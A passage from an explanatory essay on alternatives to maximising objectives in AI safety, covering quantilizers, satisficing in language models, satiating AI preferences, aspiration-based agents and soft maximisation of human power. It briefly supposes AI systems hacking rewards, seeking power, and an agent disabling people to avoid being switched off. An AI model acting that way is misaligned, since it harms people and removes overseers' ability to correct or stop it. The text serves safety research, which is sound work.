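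The cap also has to be very low. A 1% chance of (15, −5) lowers the average true utility by about 1.48, enough to make it worse than choosing (10, 0) every time. A cap of zero would be safest, if any policy can meet it.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to avoid maximising, the *quantilizer*. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those people normally take, ranks them by expected score and chooses at random from the top few per cent. If it chooses from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was. Something disastrous that people would do once in a million times would then happen at most once in 10,000. This limit holds however wrong the score is, but the quantilizer is only safe if the base distribution is fairly safe. Suppose the base distribution for the ten-unit system picks every division from (0, 10) to (10, 0) equally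 often, which gives an average true utility of −0.20. Choosing from the top half by the faulty proxy also gives −0.20, and choosing from the top tenth gives −0.63. The top tenth is better than the maximiser's −1.0 but worse than the base distribution, whereas an aspiration of 4 to 6 for each objective does not lower true utility.

### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models with a method called SITAlign. SITAlign is a constraint method that uses Lagrangian multipliers to maximise one score, such as helpfulness, subject to thresholds on others, such as harmlessness. It adjusts the probability of each next token as the model writes an answer, so different users can have different thresholds without retraining the model.

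The paper argues for thresholds on the grounds that higher scores eventually stop mattering. As evidence, it reports that GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0 to be harmless. This supports the idea that a threshold can be good enough for many purposes, but up to a tenth of the answers above it may still have been harmful. With a harmlessness threshold in place, SITAlign beat the best earlier method of this kind by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful. But SITAlign still pushes helpfulness as high as it can, so the result isn't evidence about models that stop once an answer is good enough.

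*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses AI systems that have picked up unintended wants during training, such as wanting approval for their behaviour. If a want takes little to satisfy, developers could satisfy it, which might give the system less reason to hack its rewards. This approach, called satiation, has risks. The system might try less hard, or more ambitious goals might take over. The essay also acknowledges that satiation would not keep people safe from AI systems vastly more powerful than humans.

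### Modest goals, dangerous means

A maximiser can also satisfy an aspiration. An agent told to collect at least ten apples can comply by collecting every apple in the country, so an aspiration needs upper limits as well as lower ones. Dima and colleagues' algorithm helps a little because it moves and shrinks the aspiration range, so later ranges may end below the maximum even if the first reaches it. But it doesn't rule out extreme results that the designer has declared acceptable. An agent could also hand its task to a system that maximises, unless the agent's criteria discourage this.

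Many of the ways to reach even a modest goal may be harmful, which is a harder problem. An agent designed to make only a few trillion paperclips might still predict that people will switch it off, and disable them first. Choosing at random among the acceptable plans would not help if many of them involve gaining power. SatisfIA's members don't recommend random choice, and they regard aspirations as one possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution. They rely on criteria that measure the agent's power, and would want a system to refuse tasks likely to conflict with other people's goals. The system's safety then depends on whether those criteria and refusals work, which nobody has shown for a capable system.

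Someone also has to choose the aspiration set. The climate agent's two-degree limit is a political decision, and people on low-lying islands may want a lower limit. As with homeostatic objectives, an agent that has reached its range has no reason to use up whatever the set leaves out, but it might still harm those things by accident or because a safety criterion happens to favour a harmful action.

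The guarantee also depends on a correct world model. If the apple buyer assumes that its bus reaches the market two days in three, but the bus does so only one day in three, its plan brings home 1.25 apples on average, half of what it should. The proof also requires an environment without loops, where the agent can never return to a situation it has left. Designers can arrange this by including the time in each situation's description and setting a deadline. A robot that returns to the same square an hour later is then in a new situation. This multiplies the number of situations and doesn't suit an agent that has to run indefinitely.

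Competition may favour maximisers. A trading firm would probably not buy an agent that stopped seeking profit at 5% if a rival's agent kept going. But many other jobs have a natural end, such as making a cup of tea or buying ten pieces of fruit, and customers for those may care more about reliability. Heitzig, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Outlook*, sketch agents that break a complex task into smaller ones, each with its own aspirations. Dima and colleagues note that this could work even if the overall goal is to maximise something. The smaller tasks would then have limited goals, but the top level would still have the usual problems of a maximiser.

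### Maximising human power, softly

Heitzig's later work returns to a softened form of maximising. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that increases people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn what those goals are. They measure each person's power in bits. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit, and someone who can bring about any of eight has 3. Outcomes that a person might fail to reach count for less.

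To combine the power of several people, with W1 for the first person's bits, W2 for the second's and so on, they start from

−(2^−W1 + 2^−W2 + ...).

This has the same form as the true utility in the ten-unit example, with 2 in place of e. They then apply another curve to the total, so the AI also avoids trading too much of people's power now for power later. The AI is less likely to take worse actions, but it doesn't always take the best one. For example, if one action's expected long-term value is −1 and another's is −2, a moderate setting might make the second an eighth as likely as the first.

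Heitzig and Potham chose the formula so that no gain to one person can make up for taking away another's last choice between two outcomes. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, for a total of −1. If the first drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is −1, so the total stays below −1 however much power the second gains.

This protection doesn't hold when several people share the gains. With three people at 1 bit each, the total is −1.5. If one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total rises to −1.25, so the change counts as an improvement. Protecting everyone's last choice in a larger group would require a steeper curve or a separate minimum for each person.
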